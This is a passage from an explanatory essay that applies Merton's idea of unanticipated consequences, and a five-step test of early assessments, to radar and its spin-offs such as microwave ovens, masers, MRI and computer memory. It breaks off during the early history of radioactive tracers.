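# Unanticipated consequences in computing and nuclear technology: radar, nuclear medicine, time-sharing and the ARPANET as tests of early assessments

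## Unanticipated consequences and how to test an early assessment

The ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew, began in fiscal year 1969 as a research programme of the US Department of Defense. The programme was titled "Resource Sharing Computer Networks", according to BBN, the contractor that built the network's switching computers. Resource sharing meant that a researcher at one site could use the programs, data or processing power of a computer at another. In 1971 Larry Roberts, who ran the programme, and his colleague Barry Wessler wrote in *The ARPA Network* that hardware sharing, with each site drawing part of its computing from elsewhere, was "probably the first activity within the network". Users took to electronic mail instead, which History of Computer Communications, an online history of the field, calls "the biggest surprise by far". Roberts received so much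 of it that he wrote his own program, RD, to manage his inbox, according to Technics History's *The Computer as a Communication Device* (2019).

Mail on the ARPANET looks like an unanticipated consequence, which is an effect, good or bad, that the people who took an action did not foresee. Later uses of three other technologies may also qualify: radar, which detects objects by their radio echoes; radioisotopes, the unstable forms of elements that emit radiation as they decay; and time-sharing, which lets many people at terminals use one computer at the same time. People built or funded each for one purpose, and each became important for others. In each case somebody also wrote down, early on, what the technology was for or what it would do. An early assessment is a dated statement of this kind, made before anyone knew the outcome.

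Comparing an early assessment with what followed is hard because people who know how a story ended tend to find the ending obvious (hindsight bias), and writers often choose their stories because of how they ended (a selection effect). The attempt still has practical value because a technology is easy to change only while its effects are unknown, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge called the control dilemma.

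### Merton's definition and his five sources

The term comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 paper "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action." Merton wrote that, strictly speaking, the consequences of an action are only those parts of the later situation that would not have come about without it. He added that in practice an outcome arises from the action together with the conditions in which it takes place.

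The strict definition is counterfactual and hard to satisfy. Electronic mail counts as a consequence of the ARPANET only if, without the network, messages between distant computers would not have come, or would have come later or in another form. Merton's addition is a warning against crediting a machine with effects that were due as much to a war or a fall in prices.

Merton thought organised action was a better subject for study than individuals' scattered choices, because an organisation usually states its purpose and procedure. The history of technology is testable only because such statements exist. Research agencies and university laboratories have to ask for money, and their staff have to write down what it is for.

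Merton's plainest explanation for why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions was ignorance, meaning that the necessary knowledge does not exist yet or the actor does not have it. Andrews's *Better anticipating unintended consequences* includes among its historical cases the chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants without knowing that these gases would damage the ozone layer. Another cause is error, or misjudgement, often the assumption that what worked before will work again. Andrews quotes research on a hospital that brought in a computer system for doctors' orders to reduce medical error. Patient deaths rose because the system did not perform on real wards as its planners had expected.

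Unanticipated consequences also arise from what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when someone wants the first result so much that they do not consider the later ones. Makers of cheap networked cameras and home routers hurried to market and neglected security, and in October 2016 attackers used infected devices to disrupt a large part of the internet in the United States. Ramona Pringle, Katina Michael and MG Michael were writing their editorial for Technology and Society's *The Paradox of Technological Potential* on the day of the attack.

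Basic values can have a similar effect, when people do what they think is right in itself without asking what will follow. In an example Merton took from Max Weber, Protestants who worked hard and spent little as a religious duty grew rich, and the wealth gradually weakened their austerity. Finally, a public prediction can change what it predicts. Marx forecast growing misery for workers, but socialist preaching encouraged workers to organise, and according to Merton their organisations slowed the process Marx had forecast.

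The count of five depends on the reader. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, find three obstacles in the same paper, grouping interest and values under "ideological blindness". Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists six because she treats complexity separately. The count matters less than which source of an unanticipated consequence applies, because that affects the verdict on whether people could have known. The refrigerant chemists had nowhere to look up the answer, whereas the camera makers could have looked it up but had commercial reasons not to.

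### Unintended and unanticipated

In 1936 Merton wrote only of "unanticipated" consequences. In his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure* he used "unintended" as a synonym, and most writers have since done so too. The encyclopedia entry at Econlib, an online economics library, defines the "law of unintended consequences" in terms of effects that are "unanticipated or unintended", without distinguishing the two.

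An intention is an aim, while an anticipation is a belief about what will happen. Andrews describes a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that also causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the patient to be drowsy but fully expects it, and so advises against driving. The same drug can illustrate all four combinations of intended or unintended and anticipated or unanticipated effects.

| | Intended | Unintended |
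|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | The drug relieves pain, as planned. | The drug makes the patient drowsy, as the doctor warned. |
| **Unanticipated** | The drug relieves far more pain than its makers expected. | The drug turns out to prevent blood clots, as aspirin did. |

The bottom left cell is contentious. On a strict reading it must stay empty, since nobody can intend an effect without anticipating it. Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones*, reply that this holds for the kind of effect but not for its amount. A planner may foresee that mechanising an industry will pollute the air and still be badly wrong about how much. They contrast a 0.5% rise in emissions with a 75% rise, which is the same kind of effect but calls for a quite different decision. An intended benefit can also be much larger than anticipated, and such a benefit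 belongs in the bottom left cell. They also object to treating unintended effects as harmful by default. Their example is a government that withdraws banknotes to fight tax evasion and unexpectedly promotes digital payment. The objection matters for radar and medical isotopes, since many of their later uses were welcome.

### Unanticipated by whom?

Parvin and Pollock open their paper with a conversation, a composite of several that they had themselves. An enthusiast for "smart cities" praises central traffic control because it can clear the road for ambulances. His colleague raises mass surveillance, the risk that a single hack could spread across the whole city, and the long wait that the patient will face at the hospital anyway. He agrees that there are always unintended consequences, and drops the subject. She has, of course, just anticipated them. Parvin and Pollock argue that the phrase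 lets builders disown effects that lie outside their speciality but in plain view of other people. They add in passing that when the effects turn out well, the builders readily claim them. (The phrase has other critics: Faust (2025), in *From Invisible Hands to Perversity*, treats it as neoliberal rhetoric.)

Whether an effect was unanticipated therefore depends on whose expectations are examined. The sponsor may not have known about a use that the builders privately hoped for, and the builders may have missed one that an outsider, such as a doctor or a rival engineer, saw at once. It makes sense to say that everyone missed an effect only after the search has covered the sponsor, builders and outsiders, and even then a single letter from an archive can disprove the claim.

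The people who build a technology are often the weakest sources on its side effects, partly because they don't look for them. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities about the side effects of their own work. The researchers called the question important but rarely pursued it. They had no formal method for doing so, and academia rewarded them for fast progress and publications. The interviews show that a builder's failure to mention an effect is poor evidence that it was unforeseeable, although 20 interviews, mostly about harms, cannot show how foreseeable such effects are.

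### The test

The test for each of the four technologies has five steps.

1. Find a dated statement of purpose or expected effect. A funding request, a contract or a conference paper will do. A memoir written thirty years later will not, because its author knows the ending. It also matters what sort of statement it is. Andrews separates prediction, which picks out the most likely future, from forecasting, which attaches a date to it, and from foresight, which works through several plausible futures. A statement of purpose is none of these. An engineer who asks for money to detect aircraft has claimed nothing about what else the equipment might do, so the absence of a later use from such a request is weaker evidence of a miss than its absence from a forecast.

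2. Note who made the statement and what they stood to gain. The essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* takes up an old point of Plato's, that the designer of a new system is seldom the best judge of the good or harm it will do, and adds that the designer is nonetheless the person people ask. Interest distorts in more than one direction. A vendor exaggerates. An applicant for military funds writes about military uses, whatever he hopes for in private.

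3. Establish by some measure what later became important. Numbers of users, share of traffic, patients treated and money earned are all reasonable measures, and they can disagree. Whoever runs the test should choose the measure, and the year in which to apply it, before going back to the early statement. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the measure that makes the early author look foolish, or wise.

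4. Search for anyone who foresaw it, first among the sponsor and the builders and then among outsiders. A hit needs care. If enough people speculate about a new machine, one of them will be right by luck, so it counts for more when the person gave reasons, or acted on the belief.

5. Name the kind of miss, or record that there was none.

An early assessment can differ from what happened in five ways. First, it may omit a use that later became important. Only such a use can be an unanticipated consequence in the full sense, and only if step four finds nobody else who foresaw it. Second, the assessment may name the use but rank it low. Third, the expected effect may be much larger or smaller than predicted, and Singh and Kotasthane's point about quantity applies here. Fourth, the effect may arrive years early or late. Fifth, a predicted effect may never have come, where "never" always means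 "not by the year of writing". Historians easily overlook this last kind because they mostly write about things that happened.

One document can contain several misses, and a single forecast can be wrong in both size and timing. Identifying the kind of miss doesn't explain why the author went wrong, but Merton's sources can help. For example, an engineer may leave out a use from ignorance, or because mentioning it would have annoyed the sponsor. The steps and the five kinds of miss are a working scheme made to compare these four technologies. They are not Merton's and have no standing in the literature, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

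### An invented example

Suppose that in March 1961 the chief engineer of a town's water board asks the council to pay for 40 meters that will measure flow and pressure in the mains and send the readings by telephone line to a central office. He writes that the meters will cut leakage by a third within five years and allow the board to dismiss its night inspectors. In the last line of his request, he mentions that the fire brigade might find the readings useful.

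That request is the dated statement. Its author wanted money from a council that had just complained about wasted water, so he had every reason to put leaks first. The measure is the number of requests for readings in 1975. The fire brigade made 55% of them, to find out which hydrants had enough pressure. The town's planners, who had worked out how to estimate the number of empty houses from water use at night, made 30%, and the repair crews made the remaining 15%.

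The uses differed in whether anyone had foreseen them. In 1959 the fire chief had written to the local newspaper asking for such readings, so an outsider had foreseen the brigade's use and thought it urgent. Nobody seems to have thought of counting empty houses. That method requires comparing several years of readings, and there were none before the meters ran.

The fire brigade's use is therefore one that the engineer named but ranked low, possibly because he was writing for the council and not because he doubted it. A private letter might settle that. He did not name the planners' use, and as far as the record shows, everyone else missed it too, through ignorance in Merton's sense. Leakage did fall by a third, but only in 1975, fourteen years after the request, so the timing was wrong. By then the board had 900 meters, and the night inspectors still had their jobs. The engineer had asked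 for 40 meters, so he got the size wrong if he meant that as the final number, but not if he meant it as a trial.

A historian who measured importance by money saved might well have ranked leak repair first and would have judged the engineer much more favorably.

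## Radar and what came out of it, 1935 to 1960

In early 1935 H. E. Wimperis, director of research at the British Air Ministry, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. Inventors had been proposing such "death rays" for years. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the Ministry had offered £1,000 to anyone whose ray could kill a sheep at 100 yards, but no one had succeeded. But *Tracking radar* (Bushell, 2019) recounts reports that Germany had a radio weapon, and Britain's defences were weak. Its best means of detecting a distant bomber was a 60-metre sound reflector, which gave about four minutes' warning.

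Watson-Watt, who ran the government's Radio Research Station near Slough, disguised the problem when he passed it to his assistant Arnold Wilkins. He asked how much radio power it would take to heat eight pints of water from 98 to 105 degrees Fahrenheit at a distance of five kilometres. Wilkins guessed that the water stood for an airman's blood, according to Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins*.

The reply to the Ministry modelled the airman more crudely, as 75 kilograms of water with a cross-section of one square metre. Warming him by 2°C takes about 630 kilojoules, so to do it in ten minutes, roughly a kilowatt must fall on him continuously. At 600 metres the transmitter would have to radiate 30 megawatts, even with an antenna that concentrated the beam about 160-fold. *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999) gives 5 gigawatts for a simple antenna, about what the same calculation yields without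 the concentration. By comparison, the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry radiated 10 kilowatts. An aircraft's metal skin would also have shielded the crew.

Wilkins suggested that reflected radio waves might instead be used to detect bombers. Post Office engineers had noticed a few years earlier that passing aircraft disturbed their radio reception. Watson-Watt ended his note on the death ray by calling radio detection "still difficult, but less unpromising".

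### The memorandum and the Daventry trial

Wilkins's next calculation treated the bomber as an antenna. A metal wing 25 metres across responds best to a wave twice as long, so he chose a wavelength of 50 metres. In Austin's reconstruction, each ampere in the transmitting antenna produces a field of 14.1 millivolts per metre at a bomber 8.5 kilometres away. The wing re-radiates what it absorbs, producing a field of 15.4 microvolts per metre back at the receiver, about a thousandth as strong. Broadcasting stations ran their antennas at around 15 amperes. At that current, the returning field would be roughly a tenth of a millivolt per metre after a generous allowance for losses, which ordinary receivers could detect. Watson-Watt worried that the sums might be wrong by a factor of ten, but added that "even that would not be fatal".

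Robert Watson-Watt sent a first draft of his memorandum on detecting aircraft to the Air Ministry on 12 February 1935. He proposed measuring an aircraft's distance with short pulses and fixing its position from three such distances. He also had in mind a chain of coastal stations and a way for friendly aircraft to identify themselves, according to Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision*. All of these ideas were for air defence.

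Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was responsible for the air force's research, wanted a demonstration before he funded further work. On 26 February a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam of the BBC's Daventry transmitter while Watson-Watt, Wilkins and one official observer watched a cathode-ray tube in a field some miles away. They had wired two antennas so that the signal straight from Daventry cancelled itself out, leaving only what the aircraft reflected. Their receiver had previously measured the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, according to the Science Museum Group's *Storage box for radar apparatus used by R Watson-Watt in 1935*. The trace on the tube moved when the bomber was eight miles off. The trial proved that radio could detect an aircraft, but not that it could locate one, because the BBC transmitted continuously and there was no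 pulse to time. After the trial, Dowding provided £10,000.

Others would probably have developed radar without Watson-Watt. *Radar*, a booklet by the US government's Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy (August 1945), lists a German engineer's 1904 patent for a ship detector and American naval experiments from 1922 onwards. In 1925 Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution in Washington timed radio pulses to find the height of the ionosphere. During the 1930s researchers in America, Britain, France and Germany separately thought of timing pulses reflected from ships and aircraft. The consequences of radar therefore came from a technique that several countries were about to have, and only loosely from Watson-Watt's memorandum.

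### Range, the fourth power and the magnetron

A pulse travels to the target and back at the speed of light, $c$, so the distance is $R = ct/2$, where $t$ is the time until the echo arrives. An object 1,000 yards away returns an echo after about six millionths of a second. After each pulse, the transmitter has to stay silent long enough for distant echoes to arrive. A thousandth of a second between pulses allows ranges up to 150 kilometres.

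Long range is expensive because the wave spreads out twice. On the way out, the power crossing each square metre falls with the square of the distance. The target scatters a small part of it, and that part spreads in its turn on the way back. Multiplying the two gives

$$P_r = \frac{P_t\,G\,\sigma\,A}{(4\pi)^2 R^4}$$

where $P_t$ is the transmitted power, $P_r$ the received power, $G$ the factor by which the antenna concentrates the beam, $\sigma$ the effective size of the target and $A$ the collecting area of the receiving antenna. At twice the distance the echo has a sixteenth of the power, so an engineer who wants to double the range of a set by power alone needs sixteen times as much. A narrower beam is the cheaper remedy, because it puts more of the power on the target. It also separates targets that lie close together.

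The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At the start of the war, the shortest wavelength for which engineers had good equipment was about a metre and a half. At that wavelength, a beam six degrees wide required an antenna 15 metres across, which no aircraft could carry. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a one-metre antenna would produce the same beam, but the vacuum tubes of the time generated very little power at such short wavelengths.

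The cavity magnetron solved this. Electrons leave a heated rod in the middle of a copper block, and a magnet bends their path past the mouths of several cavities in the copper. The cavities resonate, as a bottle does when someone blows across its neck, and their size determines the wavelength. John Randall and Henry Boot built one at Birmingham University in early 1940 and got kilowatts of microwaves, the radio waves between about a metre and a millimetre long. Engineers in France, Russia and Japan had made cavity magnetrons earlier without developing them, according to IEEE AESS's *History Column* (2019). Randall and Boot's version was not yet ready for military use. It had six cavities and ran continuously, whereas the tube that Henry Tizard's mission took to America that September had eight and worked in pulses, according to Ciardiello's *The development of the British cavity magnetron*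 (2022). E. C. S. Megaw and his colleagues at the General Electric Company in Wembley did the work in between.

The magnetron had already done better than one early assessment suggested. Its original form dates from 1916, when it was a way of controlling current in a vacuum tube. Brittain calls it "a device of little promise" in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*.

### Cooking

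Raytheon, in Massachusetts, made magnetrons for American radar under the engineer Percy Spencer. The American Physical Society credits him with a method that replaced weeks of skilled machining by stamping out thin slices of metal and fusing them into a block. It also repeats the story that a candy bar melted in his pocket as he stood near a working radar set. In a *Reader's Digest* version, he leaned against an open waveguide, the metal pipe that carries microwaves.

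Although he worked for Raytheon, Osepchuk (1984) calls the story a legend in *A History of Microwave Heating Applications*. Spencer's former colleagues described "a gradual process involving chance and deliberate observations by many individuals". They remembered feeling warm near radiating tubes and experimenting with popcorn. By this account, Spencer's main contribution was having the standing to make the company act.

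Heating with radio waves was not new. Doctors had long used them to warm tissue, and in 1940 a firm in Virginia began hardening plywood glue with them. In his patent application of October 1945, *Method of treating foodstuffs* (Google Patents), Spencer acknowledged that such energy "has been used before for this purpose", at frequencies up to about 50 megahertz. The patent's reference list includes a 1932 method of treating food with high-frequency oscillations and a 1936 "Electric cooking device". Spencer claimed the wavelength as new. He argued that at around 10 centimetres, the wave is about as long as the food is wide, and cooking becomes efficient enough to be commercially viable.

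Microwaves heat food mainly because a water molecule has a positive and a negative end and so tends to turn with an electric field that reverses billions of times a second. The heat released in each cubic centimetre is proportional to $f\,\varepsilon''E^2$, where $f$ is the frequency, $\varepsilon''$ measures how readily the food absorbs energy at that frequency, and $E$ is the field inside the food. If $\varepsilon''$ stayed constant, moving from 40 to 2,450 megahertz would give about sixty times the heat for the same field. But specialists had data on foods only up to 44 megahertz, and they supposed that $\varepsilon''$ would fall as frequency rose. In 1949, two years after Raytheon began selling microwave ovens, they concluded that microwaves would bring little improvement.

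Spencer's figures deserve some suspicion too. He reported hard-boiling an egg with 2 kilowatt-seconds of energy, but warming a 50-gram egg by 60 degrees takes about 10 by any method. He put the energy for baking a potato in an electric oven at 72,000 kilowatt-seconds, enough to run a two-kilowatt oven for ten hours. He was right about the use of microwaves for cooking but apparently careless about the size of their advantage, which a patent applicant has little reason to understate.

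The first microwave ovens stood nearly six feet tall and weighed about 750 pounds, and Raytheon sold them mainly to restaurants, according to the Library of Congress (2021). Tappan, a stove manufacturer, released a home model in 1955 for around $1,200. Osepchuk quotes a food technologist who doubted that the business came close to breaking even in its first 10 to 15 years. In the 1960s, the tube specialist E. W. Herold still thought universal microwave cooking was "a long way" off, shortly before a $495 countertop model opened the mass market in 1967.

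A microwave oven is a magnetron, the same device used in radar, attached to a metal box. Surplus radar sets were of little use for cooking, but Raytheon had spare capacity in its tube factory because its military orders had collapsed when the war ended.

### Radio astronomy

In late February 1942, noise swamped the British army's gun-aiming radars, and officers suspected German jamming. J. S. Hey, a physicist in the army's operational research group, compared the reports and found that the noise came from the direction of the sun. The Royal Observatory told him that a large group of sunspots was crossing the face of the sun. He concluded that the sun was emitting strong radio waves at wavelengths of several metres, but wartime secrecy kept the finding out of the journals until 1946.

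Radio astronomy had barely begun before the war. Karl Jansky of Bell Laboratories had detected radio noise from the Milky Way in the early 1930s while looking for the causes of static on telephone links, and Grote Reber, an American radio engineer, had built a dish in his yard in 1937. Few astronomers took notice of this work, but after the war many radar veterans in laboratories took an interest in it.

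Bernard Lovell worked on airborne radar during the war. In 1941 he and Patrick Blackett published a calculation that showers of cosmic-ray particles should reflect radio pulses. In December 1945 he took an army gun-laying radar to Jodrell Bank, a botanical station of Manchester University, to look for those echoes. He never found them, but he detected echoes from meteor trails, and that unexpected result led him to found an observatory.

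Surplus equipment mattered more in radio astronomy than in the other fields. Martin Ryle's group at Cambridge and astronomers in the Netherlands both used dishes from captured German Würzburg radars. In occupied Leiden in 1944, Hendrik van de Hulst had worked out that hydrogen atoms in space should emit radio waves at a wavelength of 21 centimetres when the electron's spin flips relative to the proton's. These waves pass through dust that blocks starlight, and their shift in frequency shows how fast the gas is moving. Harold Ewen and Edward Purcell detected this emission at Harvard in March 1951. Dutch astronomers confirmed it within weeks with a Würzburg dish and went on to map the spiral arms of the galaxy.

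Astronomers took from radar sensitive receivers, free dishes and a generation of physicists who knew how to detect weak signals in noise. They did not need the magnetron, which generates microwaves, because radio telescopes mostly receive signals.

### The maser and nuclear magnetic resonance

Designers kept shortening the wavelength because a shorter wave gives a narrower beam. At Bell Laboratories, Charles Townes worked on a radar with a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres, a frequency of about 24 gigahertz. Water vapour absorbs strongly near 22 gigahertz, and the absorption is broad enough to weaken a 24-gigahertz beam in damp air, so the set failed as a long-range radar.

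Townes saw that the absorption could be used to study the molecule. If a gas absorbs energy from a beam only near certain frequencies, tuning the beam and recording the losses reveals the molecule's energy levels in far finer detail than optical instruments could. After the war he persuaded Bell to let him try this on ammonia, which absorbs at a wavelength of almost exactly 1.25 centimetres. Physicists at the University of Michigan had measured that absorption in 1934 with crude equipment, but Townes could get good 1.25-centimetre tubes cheaply because the military had little use for them.

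In 1951, by then at Columbia University, Townes wanted waves shorter than any tube could generate. His solution drew on an effect Einstein had described in 1917, in which a passing wave of the right frequency causes a high-energy molecule to give up its energy as more of the same wave. Townes's group sent a beam of ammonia through an electric field that kept the high-energy molecules and removed the rest. The remaining molecules entered a metal cavity, where each emission triggered others and the wave grew. The device first worked in early 1954, according to the Nobel Prize's *Charles H. Townes*, and he named it the maser, for "microwave amplification by stimulated emission of radiation". He and Arthur Schawlow published the theory for a version using light in 1958, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960.

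Townes had the idea and the skill, and military surplus made the experiments affordable. But Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the maser independently in Moscow, so American radar was one route to it but not a necessary one.

The discovery of nuclear magnetic resonance depended even more on people who had worked on radar. A hydrogen nucleus behaves like a tiny magnet. In a strong magnetic field it can point with the field or against it, and a radio wave can flip it between these states if the wave's frequency matches the difference in energy, about 42.6 megahertz for each tesla of field. In December 1945 Purcell, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound looked for the effect in a block of paraffin wax at Harvard. All three still worked at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, the centre of American radar research. They adjusted the magnet until the wax absorbed some of a 30-megahertz signal. Felix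 Bloch, who had worked on radar countermeasures during the war, found the same effect at Stanford within weeks by another method.

The Dutch physicist Cornelis Gorter looked for nuclear magnetic resonance in 1936 and 1942 and failed to find it both times. The experiment could be attempted without radar, but radar receivers and the habits of the people who built them made success more likely. By 1960 chemists routinely used magnetic resonance to determine the structure of molecules. In 1973 Paul Lauterbur varied the field across an object so that each position had its own frequency, which turned the signal into a picture and led to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). There is no sign that anyone in 1945 expected a medical scanner.

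### Crystals, mercury and computers

A radar receiver first mixes the faint echo with a steady local signal to bring it down to a frequency that amplifiers can handle. Ordinary vacuum tubes were poor mixers for microwaves because electrons took too long to cross them, so engineers went back to a component from the earliest radio sets, a crystal with a fine wire pressed against it. The Joint Board described the crystal's revival as curious.

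The old crystals were erratic because they contained uncontrolled impurities, so wartime programmes learned to purify silicon and germanium and then add small amounts of other elements. DuPont produced very pure silicon, and a group at Purdue University made germanium that withstood unusually high voltages. In December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain at Bell Laboratories invented the transistor when they pressed two contacts onto a piece of such germanium and found that a small current through one controlled a larger current through the other. Radar work contributed the material, but the goal was older. Bell's research director, Mervin Kelly, had wanted a solid replacement for telephone switches since the 1930s. Bardeen and Brattain had spent the war on naval mines and submarine detection, not radar.

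Early computers took over a different part of radar, the tube of mercury that stored echoes. A radar used to find aircraft over land receives much larger echoes from hills and buildings. Hills and buildings don't move, so subtracting each set of echoes from the next removes them and leaves only what has moved. This requires storing each set until the next arrives. Engineers did this by turning the echoes into sound and sending them through the mercury, where sound travels at about 1,450 metres a second. A tube a metre and a half long delays them by about a thousandth of a second.

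J. Presper Eckert developed mercury tubes for radar at the University of Pennsylvania, where he was also building the ENIAC computer. By 1944 he had realised that a pulse leaving one end of the mercury could be fed back into the other and kept circulating indefinitely. Pulses and gaps could represent binary digits, so the tube could serve as a memory. Maurice Wilkes, who had also worked on radar, used mercury tubes in EDSAC at Cambridge, which ran its first program in May 1949. F. C. Williams, another radar veteran, designed the rival memory at Manchester University, which stored digits as charges on a cathode-ray tube.

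Computers, in turn, soon began to process radar data. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, George Valley, formerly of the Radiation Laboratory, led a study of American air defence. He found that people with telephones and plotting boards could not keep up with a mass raid. His study led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Telephone lines carried digital radar readings to large computers, which combined them into tracks and calculated courses for interceptors. Officers sat at screens and pointed a light gun at a track to call up information about it, years before interactive computing reached ordinary users. The design grew out of Whirlwind, an MIT machine that had begun as a flight simulator for the navy. The first SAGE centre began operating in 1958.

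### Weather

The Joint Board wrote that rain hardly affected radar. This was true of the early sets, which used long wavelengths. But the echo from a raindrop grows with the sixth power of its diameter and falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so the same drop returns over a hundred times more power at 3 centimetres than at 10. Operators looking for aircraft on the new microwave sets found patches of rain on their screens, an unwanted echo called clutter.

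Radar worked the same way for weather forecasters as for its other users, but forecasters wanted the rain echoes that others treated as clutter. A single radar showed where rain was falling over thousands of square miles and, from the strength of the echo, roughly how heavily. Military forecasters were using it before the war ended. The US Weather Bureau started with surplus navy aircraft radars, which it took over in 1946, and in 1959 it began installing a set designed for weather.

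### The *Andrea Doria*

On the night of 25 July 1956 the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* and the Swedish liner *Stockholm* collided off Nantucket, Massachusetts, killing 51 people. Officers on each ship had seen the other ship on radar well beforehand. The *Andrea Doria*'s officers detected the *Stockholm* at about 17 nautical miles. The ships were closing at around 40 knots, so the officers had about 25 minutes to avoid a collision.

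A radar screen shows where another ship is, but to learn where it is heading, an officer has to plot several positions and allow for his own ship's movement. No one on the *Andrea Doria* made a plot. She was in fog and had slowed only a little from full speed. Her captain expected to pass with the *Stockholm* on his right and steered slightly left to widen the gap. The officer on the *Stockholm* expected to pass with the *Andrea Doria* on his left and turned right. The ships collided. Their owners settled, so no court decided how to divide the blame.

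Sailors call this kind of accident a "radar-assisted collision". Captains without radar crept through fog, but those with it could keep to their timetables, and they gave up part of the added safety to go faster. The harm was unintended, but people had anticipated it. In 1948 an international conference on safety at sea warned that carrying radar did not excuse a captain from the ordinary rules for fog. Merton's "immediacy of interest" therefore fits the case better than ignorance does.

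### What insiders expected in 1945

The fullest early assessment of radar is the last chapter of the Joint Board's booklet, dated 15 August 1945. The chapter opens with some impatience at "rather uninformed speculation". It predicts that radar's direct use will be to make navigation by air and sea "entirely continuous and foolproof", and that it will have little use in cars or locomotives. It also predicts that radar by itself will have only a mild effect on daily life.

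"The biggest influence radar will have after the war is indirect", they continued. Wartime research had improved the components that radar shared with radios, televisions and hearing aids, and the electronics industry had grown as large as the prewar car industry. They expected microwave communication to flourish and thought only economics could still hold back television. Even personal radio communication was starting to look practical. They added that the navy alone had put more than 125,000 officers and men through advanced radar training, and that many of them would go into the electronics business.

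TIME magazine, writing just after the war, likewise put ships and aircraft first. It also said that a system of microwave sets could map the weather over the whole United States. It saw cost as the main obstacle, at $75,000 for a good ground set and $4,000 for a small airborne one, which it said had "little future as a household gadget". It was right about the set, but Raytheon was already using one of the set's tubes to cook food. A newsreel from the same month as the booklet, *Radar* (1945), promised a world "where any miracle seems possible", which is too vague to test against later events.

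### Radar and the five-step test

Watson-Watt's 1935 memorandum sets out a purpose, not a forecast, so leaving out microwave ovens and the study of galaxies was not an error. The Joint Board's 1945 chapter does make a forecast. The Board represented the army, the navy and the wartime research office, which had just spent some $3 billion on radar and had a strong incentive to promise the public a return. Yet the chapter makes very modest claims about radar itself, which makes its larger claim for electronics more credible.

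A use counts as important here if by 1960 it had become an industry, a public service or a field of research that would have continued without military radar. Navigation, weather radar, television, microwave telephone links, radio astronomy, magnetic resonance, transistors and computers all meet this test. SAGE does not, because it was military radar. The microwave oven barely meets it, though it would rank near the top of a list for 1990. Below are the results of the search for people who foresaw each use.

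| Later use | The Joint Board's 1945 forecast | Who else foresaw it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and air navigation | First place | Most commentators | Right use; the "foolproof" safety never came |
| Television, microwave links | Named | Broadcasters, telephone companies | No miss |
| Weather radar | Only among combat uses, outside the peacetime chapter | TIME, military forecasters | Named but ranked low |
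| Microwave oven | Not named | Raytheon; patent holders of the 1930s, for radio cooking in general | Use not named |
| Radio astronomy | Not named | Lovell, for cosmic rays | Use not named |
| Maser | Not named | Apparently nobody before 1951 | Use not named |
| Magnetic resonance | Not named | Gorter, for the physics; nobody for MRI | Use not named |
| Transistor | Not named, though crystals are | Kelly, as a goal | Use not named |
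| Computer memory | Not named | Eckert, by 1944 | Use not named |

The Joint Board missed six of the nine uses but correctly described how most of them would come about, through components and trained people, which makes its assessment hard to score. Its prediction of "innumerable applications in a wide variety of fields" could hardly have been wrong, but it also made the riskier claim that the indirect effects would be larger than the direct ones, and by 1960 that looked right.

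As far as the record shows, only the maser and medical imaging were fully unanticipated. Most of the other uses were foreseen early by at least one person, usually someone close to the equipment. Outsiders had much less chance of foreseeing them. A 1937 US government forecast of coming inventions omitted radar, which the engineers building it could not discuss. In 1945, anyone with access to the patent files could have guessed that someone would try to cook with a magnetron. Nobody could have looked up the maser, because Townes had not yet combined a wartime radar problem with a paper Einstein had published in 1917.

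## Radioisotopes from physics to medicine, 1913 to 1957

The medical use of radioisotopes is older than both the nuclear reactor and the particle accelerator, and it grew out of a failed attempt at chemical separation. By 1911 the Austrian government had given Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Manchester several hundred kilograms of lead containing a radioactive substance called radium D. Rutherford wanted the radium D on its own, and he told a young Hungarian chemist, George de Hevesy, to separate it from the lead if he was worth his salt. Hevesy tried for almost two years and "failed completely", as he put it in his Nobel lecture, *Some applications of isotopic indicators* (1944).

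He failed because radium D is itself a form of lead. Its atoms have the same number of protons as those of ordinary lead, and so the same chemistry, but a different weight. Atoms of one element that differ in this way are isotopes. Hevesy decided to make use of their identical chemistry. Radium D goes through the same chemical changes as ordinary lead, but it also gives off radiation that an instrument can detect.

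### Half-lives and tracers

An unstable nucleus has the same chance of decaying in every second, however long it has already lasted. The half-life $T$ is the time in which half of a large collection decays. After a time $t$, the number of radioactive atoms left is

$$N = N_0\,2^{-t/T}$$

and the number that decay each second is $N \ln 2 / T$. Very few atoms are enough for a measurement. Phosphorus-32 has a half-life of 14.3 days, so a sample with 37,000 decays a second (one microcurie) contains about 66 billion atoms, which together weigh less than four trillionths of a gram.

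In Hevesy's example of the tracer principle, a gram of lead is mixed with enough radium D to give a million units on the instrument. After any series of chemical operations, a sample that gives one unit contains a millionth of the lead, or one microgram. In Vienna he and Fritz Paneth, who had also failed to separate radium D, used the method to measure how much lead chromate dissolves in water. They found about 40 micrograms of lead per litre, and published the method in 1913.

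If two anecdotes are true, Hevesy thought early on about using tracers in living things. Myers (1979), in *Georg Charles de Hevesy*, writes that Hevesy suspected his Manchester landlady of reusing leftover meat in hash. He put a trace of radioactive material on the scraps he left on his plate, and a few days later showed her that the hash was radioactive. Pallo, in *Significant Stages in the Biochemical Research Work of Gyorgy Hevesy*, reports that over tea in 1913 Hevesy told the physicist Henry Moseley how interesting it would be to trace the tea through the body. The idea seemed utopian because nobody knew of an isotope of hydrogen or oxygen that could label water.

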